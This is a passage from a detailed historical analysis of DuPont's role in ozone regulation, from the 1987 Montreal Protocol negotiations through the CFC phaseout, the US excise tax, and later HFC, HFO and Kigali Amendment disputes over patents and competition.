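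By then, some of the president's advisers wanted to reopen the whole question. Paul Gigot, a White House fellow on leave from journalism, had asked in February whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified deep cuts. The main opponents were Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and the White House science office. Interior argued that Europe and Japan should first have to give up CFC sprays, as the United States had in 1978. Negroponte (1987), in *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese*, replied that the United States had tried this argument four years earlier. Other countries had rejected it because Americans still used more CFCs per person than Europeans did, and because most of the CFCs in the air came from American production.

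In May the Council of Economic Advisers backed the cuts, though Hodel's side might have expected it to be an ally. Thomas Moore, a member of the Council, gave the calculation in a memo included in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). A freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 skin cancer deaths among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. Another 30% cut would prevent 78,700 more, a benefit worth $106 billion, or around $1.35 million per life. At the same value per life, the first step would be worth about $1.3 trillion, roughly 100 times its cost, which Moore put at no more than $13 billion.

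The estimate assumed that people would not spend less time in the sun and that cancer treatment would not improve. It also depended on the EPA's models of ozone loss. But even if it overstated the benefits tenfold, the first step would still have been a good investment.

The health case for the second step was weaker. In Moore's figures, the first step accounted for 93% of the lives saved. According to Claussen's draft testimony, a freeze alone would prevent 92 million skin cancers in the United States, compared with 97 million if the world halved its production. On these models, the freeze that DuPont wanted would have achieved most of the health benefit. But the models left out whatever was causing the ozone hole. The State Department and the EPA also wanted the deeper cut because it would create a market for substitutes.

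The Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet group handling the issue, sent President Reagan a list of options in June. Only the State Department and the EPA supported an automatic second cut. Six other agencies, including Justice and Defense, wanted it to depend on a majority vote, and Commerce, Interior and the science office didn't want to schedule it at all. The council also warned that if the talks failed, Congress and the courts might force cuts on American companies alone. Fear of this had probably moved DuPont in 1986. The threat had since become more credible, because the Senate had voted 80 to 2 for a treaty with an automatic cut of at least 50%, and bills in both houses would have cut American CFCs by up to 95% whatever other countries did.

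On June 18, the day he met with the council, Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By June 24 he had initialed the State Department's position on every disputed point. According to the National Security Archive, Benedick credited Shultz's behind-the-scenes interventions. The archive also gives weight to the economists' study and notes that the Iran-Contra hearings had weakened conservatives in the administration that month. Doctors had also removed two skin cancers from Reagan. Nobody has established which of these factors mattered most.

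### What the treaty required

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons, and used 1986 as the baseline. For CFCs, the limits on both production and consumption were:

| Twelve-month periods starting | Limit, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% |
| July 1993 | 80% |
| July 1998 | 50% |

The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30 would have consumed 80. The treaty weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys and limits the weighted total, so a country could keep more of one CFC by giving up more of another. This would have suited Japan, which could keep more of its CFC-113 by cutting other CFCs. Halons faced only a freeze, which started later.

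The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) allowed a country's production at the last stage to exceed the 50% limit by up to 15% of its 1986 level, either to supply developing countries or to take over production from another party. The second cut was automatic, as Reagan had approved. Parties could cancel it only by a two-thirds vote, and the countries voting to cancel had to account for two thirds of the parties' consumption.

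A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could put off the limits for ten years, as long as it stayed below that level. The aim was to attract countries that had done little to cause the problem and wanted refrigerators. But under this rule China, with over a billion people, could in principle have used more than 300,000 tonnes a year. The White House working group had warned in May that the concessions then under discussion could double the global ceiling on production if countries used them fully.

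The treaty would enter into force on January 1, 1989, or as soon after that as at least 11 countries or regional organizations, together accounting for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from them within a year. Within three years, parties would list products containing the chemicals, such as air conditioners, and then ban imports of these from outsiders. They would also study whether to ban imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them, which could include most electronics. A country outside the treaty could avoid the restrictions by showing that it was following the treaty's rules.

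### How the terms changed the incentive to join

The entry-into-force rule protected countries that ratified early. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States and the European Community each used 30% of the world's CFCs, Japan used 10%, and everyone else used the other 30%. If the Community stayed out, the remaining countries would account for 70%, so other holdouts with even 4% could keep the treaty from taking effect. In practice, the United States could ratify with little risk of being bound while Europe was not. In the earlier model's terms, the treaty could give DuPont G or leave it at N, but would not by itself put it at U. The EPA could still do that with a domestic rule.

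A high threshold gives each large consumer something close to a veto. Benedick suspected that some agencies in Washington wanted to use this to stop the treaty. In June 1987 he wrote that Interior and the science office were trying to prevent an agreement by raising demands such as participation by most or all potential producers. But a weaker version of the same demand strengthened the final treaty, because it ensured that a large part of the market would be covered by the treaty when the trade restrictions began.

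A small country might export refrigerators worth 90 and have to spend 20 to switch to a new refrigerant. If treaty members buy a tenth of its exports, staying out costs it 9 in lost sales, which is less than the cost of switching, so it stays out. If they buy two thirds, staying out costs it 60, so it joins. A country outside the treaty could expect most of the richest markets to be closed to it, although two thirds of CFC consumption is not exactly two thirds of the refrigerator market.

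The restrictions also affected countries that bought CFCs. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption. Each tonne it sold them would count against its own allowance, so producers would have good reason to supply parties first. A country without CFC plants might therefore find CFCs easier to get by joining and using the ten-year delay than by staying out.

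American officials wanted the restrictions for this reason and because they would protect American companies from unfair competition, which the 1986 authorization called an "ancillary effect." This protection mattered to DuPont. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the company's support for the treaty had also depended on American officials making sure that its terms gave European producers no competitive advantage. The protection may also help explain why Interior, which opposed most of the cuts, supported the trade restrictions.

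None of this could force the Community to ratify, because the restrictions would take effect only after the treaty did. The main pressure on Europe had to come from diplomacy, public opinion and the possibility that the United States would act without Europe. According to Thomas's draft testimony to Congress in May, if the talks failed, the EPA would consider acting alone or with "like-minded" countries, and would look for measures to push others to follow.

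### Did DuPont tip the outcome?

Maxwell and Briscoe call DuPont's decision to support international regulation "the critical moment" in the controversy. Falkner comes close to this view, writing that DuPont "single-handedly destroyed" the industry's united front and that the treaty owed a great deal to the change in corporate attitudes. Falkner argues more broadly that when businesses conflict over regulation, governments can find allies among them, and no single lobby can claim to speak for industry.

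This is partly right, but "single-handedly" is too strong if the Alliance had moved first, even with DuPont working behind the scenes. Falkner also thinks business had its greatest influence after 1987, when governments depended on companies to develop and sell substitutes. This later influence is easier to show than a large effect on the original treaty.

Benedick's history of the negotiations, *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), gives American leadership a much larger part. Benedick was the chief US negotiator, so he had reason to think diplomacy mattered, but documents released since then support much of his account. The State Department asked for far more than DuPont wanted, kept asking when Europe refused, and held its position even though only the EPA fully agreed with it in the cabinet.

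The political scientist Peter Haas credits an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and officials in several countries who shared an understanding of the problem and how to solve it. The cabinet papers also give this some support. Robert Watson, who ran NASA's research on the upper atmosphere, spoke at the May 20 meeting on the treaty, and Shultz attributed much of the growing international agreement to research by American agencies. The network could also help explain DuPont's reversal, since the company's own atmospheric scientist worked with the same models. It is less useful for explaining Britain's position, since British scientists had discovered the ozone hole but their government was still among the most reluctant in Europe. The scientists seem to have had the most influence where an agency like the EPA already wanted to act on their findings.

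Scott Barrett focuses more on why countries joined the protocol and stayed in it. He argues that because of its trade restrictions, once enough countries had joined, the others did better by joining than by staying out. This is tipping in the strict sense, but the actors are governments and the cause is the treaty's design. His argument doesn't explain why the United States pushed for such a treaty.

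Sunstein's answer to that question is that Americans stood to gain far more than they would pay. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) summarizes his argument and notes the contrast he draws between early American support and British reluctance. A 2012 post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog objects that Sunstein's account rewrites history by crediting a cost-benefit analysis that didn't drive events. The dates support both sides to some extent. The State Department settled on its position in November 1986, six months before the Council of Economic Advisers finished its study, so the study can't have produced the proposal. But it arrived just as the cabinet was deciding whether to abandon the proposal, and Benedick reported that it dismayed opponents and won over some undecided officials. The large benefits may also have mattered before anyone calculated them, because a threat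 of hundreds of thousands of cancer deaths would get attention without a formal analysis.

These accounts mostly explain different steps, so nearly all of them can be right. The claim that DuPont tipped the outcome is weaker, because it depends on others having followed DuPont's lead. European producers distrusted DuPont's statement, the American government went well beyond it, and the Alliance had already changed its position. DuPont probably contributed mainly by no longer obstructing regulation.

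### If DuPont had kept opposing limits

Continued opposition from DuPont probably wouldn't have prevented the negotiations. According to Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), which draws on Benedick's book, the governments that met in Vienna in March 1985 set 1987 as the target for a binding protocol, over the objections of European industry. That was eighteen months before DuPont's statement. The lawsuit, the EPA's deadline and the ozone hole would also have existed without the statement.

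DuPont's change may have had more effect in the cabinet in May and June 1987. When Shultz wrote to Attorney General Edwin Meese to defend the American position, he cited the changed views of American industry and the European Community as evidence of a growing consensus. If DuPont had not changed its position and the Alliance had fought every limit as it had in 1980, Shultz could have cited only the European Community. Hodel could have said that the State Department was negotiating against the country's largest producer and everyone who bought from it. The president had no answer on June 18, and only two agencies supported the automatic second cut, so this might have changed the decision on that cut.

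On the other hand, Reagan approved a 50% cut that DuPont and much of the industry didn't want, so industry opposition clearly wasn't decisive on its own. Shultz and Benedick both called unilateral controls the worst possible outcome for American industry, and they could have used that argument on a hostile DuPont. The Senate vote suggests that the Senate would probably have approved a treaty too. Eighty senators supported the resolution, 13 more than the two-thirds majority a treaty needs if all 100 vote. Some of them might have given way to an organized campaign by CFC users, but the Senate later approved the protocol unanimously.

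If DuPont had opposed regulation, British and French officials would have had a good reply to Benedick's complaints about their chemical companies. They could have asked why Europe should accept cuts that America's own producers called unnecessary. But less suspicion of American motives might have partly offset this, since nobody would have thought DuPont was trying to sell a secret substitute.

Governments would probably still have adopted a treaty in 1987 or soon after. It would likely have included a freeze and a 20% cut, since most American agencies and the European Community supported both by the spring. The automatic cut to 50% is much less certain. By the models of the time, omitting that cut would have made little difference to skin cancer, but it would have weakened the incentive to build plants for substitutes and left governments with more to cut when the evidence of ozone loss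 got worse the following year.

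## From 1988 to 1996: DuPont's phaseout decision and the race to sell substitutes

### Three weeks in March 1988

In February 1988, five months after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, three US senators asked DuPont to honor its 1975 pledge and stop making CFCs. Richard Heckert, whom the Science History Institute lists as DuPont's chairman and chief executive from 1987 to 1989, refused in a letter dated March 4. In the part reprinted in the campaign report *Du Pont*, he wrote that the company stood by the pledge, but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions."

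By then, scientists had flown through the Antarctic ozone hole and found the chlorine monoxide that linked it to CFCs. DuPont evidently did not think a seasonal loss over Antarctica was enough to require it to act on its pledge.

On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, published a review of the measurements. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the panel found ozone losses of 1.7% to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere, and up to 6% in winter. The usual models had predicted losses only in the long term, and nobody could yet explain why ozone was falling so soon.

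On March 24 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Mack McFarland, who had worked on the company's 1986 review, was the panel's only member from industry. As soon as the findings were public, he and Joe Steed told the head of the Freon division that CFC production had to stop almost entirely if the stratosphere was to recover. Senior management agreed in less than a week. Maxwell and Briscoe don't say whether McFarland had warned anyone at DuPont before Heckert wrote to the senators.

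The decision went much further than DuPont's 1986 position. In 1986 the company had asked governments for a limit without specifying its size, and in September 1987 it still saw no need for the treaty to require cuts. Now it planned to stop making CFCs entirely, although the treaty required only a 50% cut, and it committed to this without waiting for a rule that would bind its competitors.

DuPont's commitment was still loose. The company would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available, according to NJIT, and the Los Angeles Times noted in April that it had given no timetable. Joseph Glas wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company wanted an orderly transition by the turn of the century. He also urged governments to ratify the protocol faster and begin considering further steps, so DuPont was again asking for an international rule.

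### Science or profit

Very little that affected DuPont's profits changed between March 4 and March 24. CFC prices, the cost of substitutes and the state of the company's research were all about the same. The Senate approved the treaty that month, but this must have been expected after the 80 to 2 vote in 1987. The panel's report was the one big change, so science explains the date of the decision much better than profit does.

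The report also showed a measured loss of ozone, which had been DuPont's standard of evidence since at least 1979. After March 15 the company could no longer say, as it had in 1986, that measurements showed no persistent change.

DuPont's managers later said that science was their only reason for the phaseout. Dwight Bedsole told Congress, "Not one time that week did anyone discuss" what the decision would do to the company's finances. Even if this is true, they may not have needed to discuss it. CFCs accounted for 2.2% of DuPont's revenue and 0.9% of its employees in 1986, according to figures cited in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023). The treaty was going to halve production anyway, and DuPont was already working on replacements.

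Maxwell and Briscoe therefore argue that the company had made its choice in 1986 and that the panel only sped it up. Mike Harris of ICI took a similar view at the time, saying it had been clear that "ultimately there won't be any fully halogenated CFCs around." This explanation seems slightly too simple given Heckert's letter, because a company that had already decided to leave the business could have told the senators so and taken the credit three weeks earlier.

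The panel's findings could also have moved DuPont by changing what it expected governments to do. Its officials knew that regulators would soon tighten the schedule and that an announcement would lead customers to speed up their plans to switch. Malloy, the vice-president who wanted DuPont to get the public credit, warned that other producers would announce their withdrawal if DuPont didn't. So we can use the events of March to distinguish the influence of new science from that of a new business opportunity, but we can't tell from them whether DuPont acted on its own belief in the science or on its expectation that regulators would believe it.

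DuPont's later treatment of HCFCs is a useful comparison because protecting ozone conflicted with its plans to sell them. Around 1990, environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs because they still destroy some ozone. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs. It told Congress that other technologies would not be ready in time and that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment. The argument had some merit, since refrigerator makers without HCFCs might have kept using CFCs for longer. But DuPont accepted limits on the most damaging HCFCs only in 1991, after Congress had restricted them. That same year, its executives were encouraging the EPA to phase out CFCs faster.

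Science probably determined when DuPont gave up CFCs, and the prospect of selling substitutes probably made the decision affordable. The company moved more slowly when the science threatened the substitutes themselves.

### Who followed DuPont

Allied-Signal and Pennwalt also said in 1988 that they would leave the CFC business. The French producer Atochem had opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, but in March 1988, the month of DuPont's announcement, it partnered with Allied-Signal to develop substitutes (GAO described the partnership to Congress in May 1989). The two firms had presumably been talking for some time, so the treaty is a likelier cause of the partnership than DuPont's example.

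Some customers moved faster than any producer. In April, 15 makers of foam food containers promised to stop using the most harmful CFCs by the end of the year. They could set a firm deadline because HCFC-22 was already on sale, and the Food and Drug Administration approved it that year for fast-food foam.

Companies that made or serviced cooling equipment were much less happy. They had been DuPont's political allies for over a decade, and they now worried about finding refrigerant for billions of dollars' worth of existing machines. Joseph McGuire, of the air-conditioning trade association, told The Christian Science Monitor that he hoped governments would not turn the 50% cut into a complete phaseout.

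Governments were already moving toward a phaseout. In September 1988 Lee Thomas of the EPA said for the first time that countries must go beyond the Montreal Protocol, citing the Ozone Trends Panel (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988)). In May 1989 about 80 countries meeting in Helsinki issued a nonbinding declaration calling for an end to CFCs by 2000.

### Joint toxicity testing

Before companies could sell a substitute widely, they had to know whether it was safe to breathe and handle. GAO described three stages of testing. The first tested for immediate harm from inhaling, swallowing or touching the chemical. The second covered repeated exposure, including effects on genes and development. Companies could finish both within a year. The third covered lifetime exposure, including cancer and effects on later generations, and took three to four years. A producer would decide whether to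 sell the chemical only after completing all three.

More than a dozen chemical companies shared this work through the Program for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing (PAFT). Cooperation made sense because several firms were developing the same molecules, and testing HFC-134a separately would have meant each paying for the same results. A bad result would also have hurt every firm that planned to sell the compound, and a good one gave no firm an edge over the others. The firms competed on how cheaply they could make it, so they kept their production methods to themselves.

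PAFT's chairman was writing to the EPA by January 1988, two months before DuPont's phaseout decision. This supports Maxwell and Briscoe's view that the industry had started to move before the panel's report.

The arrangement made it harder for the EPA to check the results. PAFT's rules barred members from disclosing test information on their own unless a country's regulations required it. When the EPA asked American producers for data in December 1987, two of the seven provided none. One promised the data by March, missed that date, and in June referred the agency to PAFT's chairman. The EPA was slow too, and did not invite PAFT to a meeting until December 1988. PAFT said it intended to publish its results, but until then the agency depended on the companies' schedule.

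American companies had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but most of the proposed substitutes, including HFC-134a, were already on the government's list of existing chemicals, so anyone could make them in any amount without a safety review, even if nobody had ever sold them. GAO urged the EPA to require notice before companies put them to significant new uses.

### The contest with ICI

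In July and September 1988 DuPont announced plans for commercial production of HFC-134a, HCFC-141b and HCFC-142b at sites in Michigan and Texas. It also had a pilot plant in New Jersey making trial quantities of HCFC-123. ICI announced in November that it would spend about $50 million on an American plant to make HFC-134a by 1992. The main producers had reported the following spending by May 1989:

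| Company | Reported spending | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Over $30 million in 1988 on research and production | Commercial production planned in Michigan and Texas; pilot plant in New Jersey |
| ICI | About $83 million on the search for substitutes | Two pilot plants; $50 million American plant planned for 1992 |
| Allied-Signal | Over $250 million planned over ten years | Pilot plant |
| Atochem | No separate figure | Pilot plant |

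The figures cover different periods, so they don't give a precise ranking of the companies. But DuPont spent at most a few million dollars more in 1988 than Allied-Signal planned to spend in an average year, and ICI's total was in the same range. If DuPont was far ahead in 1986, it is surprising that two and a half years later its rivals were investing on the same scale and sending customers samples of the same compounds.

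ICI's choice of location also mattered because it planned to sell HFC-134a in direct competition with DuPont, in the market DuPont had dominated. The FTC's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988) reports that ICI's American subsidiary held only 2.1% of the US consumption allowances for CFCs, while DuPont held 45.9%. Maxwell and Briscoe write that each large company intended to specialize in certain compounds, which would limit competition, but specialization doesn't seem to have limited competition in HFC-134a, the most valuable refrigerant.

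### How the cap created windfall profits

In August 1988 the EPA gave each American producer free allowances based on what it had made in 1986. Firms could trade them, but the total would shrink on the treaty's schedule. The allowances were scarce from the start. American output of CFC-11 had grown by 11% from 1986 to 1987 and output of CFC-12 by 14%, so returning to the 1986 level meant a cut of 10% or more.

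Suppose a pound of CFC costs 60 cents to make and sells for 70 cents. If the cap creates a shortage and buyers bid the price up to $1.50, the producer's margin rises from 10 cents to 90 cents without the firm doing anything new. DuPont's consumption allowances were roughly 300 million pounds a year before the cuts began, so each extra 10 cents in price would have been worth about $30 million a year to the company at that volume.

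The EPA estimated that this would bring the whole industry a $7.2 billion windfall. The agency proposed charging fees, auctioning the allowances, or requiring recycling and other controls. Steed told the Los Angeles Times that DuPont expected no windfall and that such measures would only slow the development of alternatives.

The FTC's economists disagreed. They pointed out that a company decides whether to develop a product by comparing its expected costs and returns, and can borrow if the project looks profitable. A firm as large as DuPont did not need CFC profits to pay for a plant. They also argued that the windfall could discourage innovation, because a new substitute would reduce demand for CFCs and make the allowances less valuable.

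Suppose, for example, that a substitute would earn its maker $50 million a year but lower the price of CFCs by 20 cents a pound. DuPont would lose about $60 million a year on its 300 million pounds of allowances, so it would do better to wait. ICI's subsidiary, with about 14 million pounds, would lose less than $3 million and should go ahead. Once ICI does, DuPont loses the $60 million anyway, so it should launch its own version too. The numbers are invented, and there is no evidence that either company calculated this way. But competition from a firm with few allowances may have done a lot to prevent the delay the EPA feared.

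### The excise tax

The FTC's economists favored auctions, and the Justice Department thought the EPA had the power to hold them. GAO was less sure. It suggested that Congress act instead, because the United States might have trouble complying with the treaty if a court struck down an auction that had already replaced the allowances.

Congress taxed ozone-depleting chemicals in its 1989 budget law, starting on January 1, 1990. (Maxwell and Briscoe mistakenly attribute the tax to the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990.) The tax on each pound was a base rate multiplied by how much ozone the chemical destroyed relative to CFC-11. The base rate began at $1.37, about twice the price of the product, according to ILSR, a research group. It reached $3.35 in 1993 and $5.35 in 1995, and rose by 45 cents each year after that under *26 USC 4681*.

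When output is capped, a tax comes first out of the producers' windfall. If a pound costs 60 cents to make and buyers will pay $2.50 for the capped amount, the windfall is $1.90. A tax of $1.37 takes most of that without changing the price, because buyers are already paying the most they will for that amount. If buyers will pay only $1.50, the windfall is 90 cents and the $1.37 tax exceeds it. Producers then make less than the cap allows until the price rises to $1.97, which covers the production cost and the tax. *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, Boroshok's article for the Internal Revenue Service, describes the tax both as a way to recover windfalls and as a way to cut use below the treaty's limits.

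The government collected $580 million from the tax in 1992 and $757 million in 1993. Almost two thirds of the 1993 total came from CFC-12. These sums are large relative to the EPA's estimate of $7.2 billion, but not all of the money was recovered windfall. Some came from taxing inventories and imported goods, for example.

The tax on imports dealt with the old complaint about unilateral regulation. Importers paid tax on the CFCs in a foreign car's air conditioner and on CFCs used to make a product that no longer contained any, so an American computer maker did not have to compete with untaxed foreign machines. About half of the $80 million collected on imported products in 1993 came from electronics cleaned with CFC-113. Congress also let producers export limited amounts of CFCs tax-free, partly so that countries outside the treaty could buy them cheaply and have less reason to build their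 own plants.

The tax that took DuPont's windfall on CFCs also removed the price disadvantage of the substitutes, because Congress did not tax HCFCs or HFCs. Adding the 1993 tax to CFC-12's 1987 price brings it to about $4.05 a pound, slightly above the top of the range DuPont had expected to charge for HFC-134a.

### London, Copenhagen and the fund

Developing countries had little reason to accept a full phaseout on the original terms. They argued that industrialized countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs and had caused the problem. But their own use was growing quickly, and the treaty might have failed if they had stayed out.

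Governments meeting in London in June 1990 agreed to end CFC production by 2000. They also added ten more CFCs and the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform to the treaty. The industrialized countries set up a multilateral fund to help developing countries pay for the change and promised them easier access to the technology. But they refused to make licensing compulsory, so chemical companies in developing countries had no right to learn how to make HFC-134a, even though refrigerator makers there could get help buying it. The refusal protected DuPont and the other companies that had invested in substitutes.

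Maxwell and Briscoe consider the industry's position critical to the London agreement, because DuPont's phaseout plan had shown that substitutes were feasible. This is stronger evidence of DuPont's influence than anything from 1986 or 1987. Governments negotiating in London chose 2000 as their phaseout date, and they could point to the largest producer's plan to stop making CFCs by about then.

The dates moved again in October 1991. After new findings that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, DuPont said it would stop making halons in 1994 and CFCs in 1996 (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991)). Four months later, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would end CFC production by the end of 1995, whatever other countries did. DuPont had feared unilateral regulation in 1986, but by 1992 it already planned to meet nearly the same deadline,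 and a faster phaseout would bring forward its sales of substitutes.

In November 1992 governments met in Copenhagen, tightened the phaseout schedule and brought HCFCs under the treaty. EPA (1993) turned the changes into American rules, after considering petitions from environmental groups and from the Alliance. HCFCs would stay in use past 2000, but their makers now knew they were investing in temporary products. In 1990 Congress had already set an eventual end for HCFC-22, the most widely used HCFC.

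### Did the treaty cause the innovation?

Dugoua's study, published in the Review of Economics and Statistics in 2025, is the first to measure whether work on substitutes came before or after the treaty. It follows 14 molecules, 12 from a December 1988 assessment of how possible substitutes would behave in the atmosphere and two from histories of the treaty. Dugoua searched American patents and a large database of scientific articles for every known name of each molecule, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the molecules.

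Patenting might have risen after 1987 for unrelated reasons, such as a general boom in chemical research. To allow for this, Dugoua compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that have no connection to ozone. The comparison group was the 28 whose earlier trends were closest to those of the substitutes. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in patents per comparison chemical from the change in patents per substitute.

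Dugoua found a similar pattern. From 1988 to 1992, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than the comparison would predict, an increase of nearly 400% from a baseline average of 5.4. The increase for articles was about 13 a year through 1995, from a baseline average of 2.2. The effect becomes statistically clear in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles.

About 40% of the patents mentioned more than one molecule, so this method counts some patents more than once. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 substitutes as a single group and compared it with a mix of other chemicals, weighted to match the group's earlier history. The increases were smaller but still large, at 135% for patents and about 180% for articles. These figures are probably safer to use.

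Dugoua also tested whether companies had kept finished substitutes secret. If they had, patent filings should have spiked after the treaty, because several firms were working on the same molecules and the first to file would win the patent. The monthly counts rose only gradually, and most of DuPont's patents came after 1989. Within weeks of the treaty, DuPont and Allied-Signal did file some patents that later inventors cited often, so they probably had a head start on some technologies. Companies could also have had know-how that they never patented. But the results fit very badly with the claim that DuPont had a finished set of substitutes in 1986.

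It is harder to say how much of the increase the treaty itself caused. The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont's phaseout announcement came only six months after Montreal, and the effect appears in 1989, after all three. None of these events affected the comparison chemicals, so comparing against them can't separate the events' effects. Dugoua acknowledges that the estimate also includes the effects of the later amendments and the national laws that carried them out. Public alarm is a less likely explanation, because patents rose sharply for nearly all the substitutes used only in industrial processes that consumers never saw.

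Dugoua concludes that the treaty's modest but binding cut made companies invest in substitutes, which lowered the expected cost of further cuts and allowed governments to agree in London and Copenhagen to targets that had been out of reach in 1987. The order of events fits this account well, though worsening ozone measurements were also pushing governments toward deeper cuts. Dugoua also found that 87% of the 566 firms that filed patents on substitutes after 1987 had not done so before. These newcomers filed 43% of the patents.

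### Customers who stopped buying fluorocarbons

DuPont expected foreign spray-can makers and some foam producers to stop using fluorocarbons altogether, and it expected recycling to supply much of the refrigerant for existing machines. Demand for CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell even faster than the company had planned.

The biggest surprise was in electronics. CFC-113, the solvent used to clean circuit boards, was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. DuPont planned to develop a replacement solvent that customers could use in the same equipment. Instead, many electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or changed their manufacturing process so that the boards did not need cleaning. The environmental manager of one large firm told Maxwell and Briscoe that a ban was coming sooner or later and "we would be better off moving at our own pace."

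These losses weakened the profit case for regulation. If substitutes sold for three times the price of CFCs but replaced only 25% of the old tonnage, revenue would fall by 25%. DuPont could not have known in 1986 or 1988 how much of the tonnage it would keep, because that depended as much on its customers' engineers as on its own chemists.

Price was a smaller obstacle than DuPont had feared in the 1970s. DuPont expected growth to come from refrigeration and air conditioning. Carmakers were moving quickly to HFC-134a, although some of their executives already worried about its effect on the climate.

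## Did the pattern repeat? HFCs and PFOA, 1997 to 2026

DuPont replaced much of its CFC business with HFCs in the 1990s and soon had another product to defend. HFCs don't deplete the ozone layer, but a kilogram of HFC-134a traps roughly 1,400 times as much heat over a century as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, rich countries agreed to limit their total emissions of six kinds of greenhouse gas, including HFCs, but the treaty set no separate limit for HFCs. Producers argued that companies should prevent leaks and recover used gas, and that governments should not restrict sales.

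By 2009 the main American producers supported a gradual cut in HFCs, and so did the Alliance, by then renamed the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy. This is what we should expect if producers back rules once they have a substitute, because two of them had one by then.

### HFO refrigerants and the 2016 Kigali Amendment

In 2006 the European Union decided to bar refrigerants with more than 150 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide from the air conditioners of new cars, starting with new models. HFC-134a was far over the limit. Honeywell, the successor to Allied-Signal, worked with DuPont on a replacement called HFO-1234yf. It is a hydrofluoroolefin (HFO), an HFC with a double bond between two carbon atoms. Hydroxyl reacts quickly with that bond, so the gas lasts for days in the air, while HFC-134a lasts about 14 years. The warming effect of HFO-1234yf is far below the European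 limit.

The European rule came before the product was ready. The two companies signed their production agreements in 2010, four years after the European decision. The rule created the market, the companies developed something to sell in it, and they then had reason to want similar rules elsewhere. So the HFC case doesn't show that a substitute came first and support for regulation followed.

In October 2016, after seven years of negotiations, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to add HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. Under the Kigali Amendment, developed countries must cut HFC production and consumption by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries must cut by 80% by 2045, and a smaller group that includes India must cut by 85% by 2047. India had worried about how much its manufacturers would pay for patented refrigerants. HFC use was growing by 10% to 15% a year in 2016, largely because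 HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs, according to *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. World HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The secretariat expects the cuts to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

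### Who held the patents

DuPont couldn't keep HFC-134a to itself for long, since ICI and others could make it too. HFO-1234yf, by contrast, is covered by patents. Honeywell sued the French producer Arkema over one of them in Germany in 2009, according to CHEManager (2017), and the two have fought over patents in Europe and the United States since. DuPont moved its refrigerants into a new company, Chemours, in 2015. Chemours says its patents and other intellectual property extend into the mid-2030s, according to Climate Control News' *Ruling protects HFO-1234yf*, and hundreds of millions of vehicles now use HFO-1234yf.

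A rule that only one patented product can satisfy may give the product's owners a monopoly. In December 2011 the European Commission opened a competition case over the 2010 agreements. Only Honeywell and DuPont then produced the one refrigerant on sale that met the car rule, according to Refindustry's *The antitrust investigation over cooperation between Honeywell and DuPont has closed*. In its formal objections, the Commission took the preliminary view that the agreements might have limited the refrigerant's availability and technical development (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2014). Honeywell replied that sharing an expensive and risky project had allowed the companies to meet the European deadline, Cooling Post reported.

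The complainants were rivals and customers who stood to pay for the rule, namely the producers Arkema and Mexichem and the European carmakers' association. All three withdrew their complaints in 2017, and the Commission then closed the case, according to Cooling Post's *EC ends R1234yf antitrust investigation*. The FTC also closed an American investigation. Neither agency found a violation, but because the complaints were withdrawn, the European case never fully tested the companies' defense. Arkema also filed a new complaint in June 2017, accusing Honeywell of abusing a dominant position.

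An American lawsuit gives the clearest evidence of how patents affect a company's political positions. In 2015 the EPA barred HFCs from several uses, including new car air conditioners. Arkema and Mexichem, which made HFC-134a, challenged the rule. Honeywell and Chemours joined the case to defend it, as did NRDC. In August 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could not use its power over ozone-depleting chemicals to make companies give up HFCs they had already adopted.

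All four companies sold fluorocarbons in the same market and could read the same climate science. Honeywell and Chemours, which had the strongest positions in the substitute, wanted the rule, while Arkema and Mexichem fought it. The two opponents also had links to the 1980s industry, since Arkema descends from Atochem and Mexichem had bought what was once ICI's fluorocarbon business. In the earlier model, G was probably above N for Honeywell and Chemours, which was doubtful for DuPont in 1986. The rule also burdened their rivals more than it did Honeywell and Chemours, which is the condition Salop and Scheffman describe.

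### The AIM Act and the dispute over loosening it

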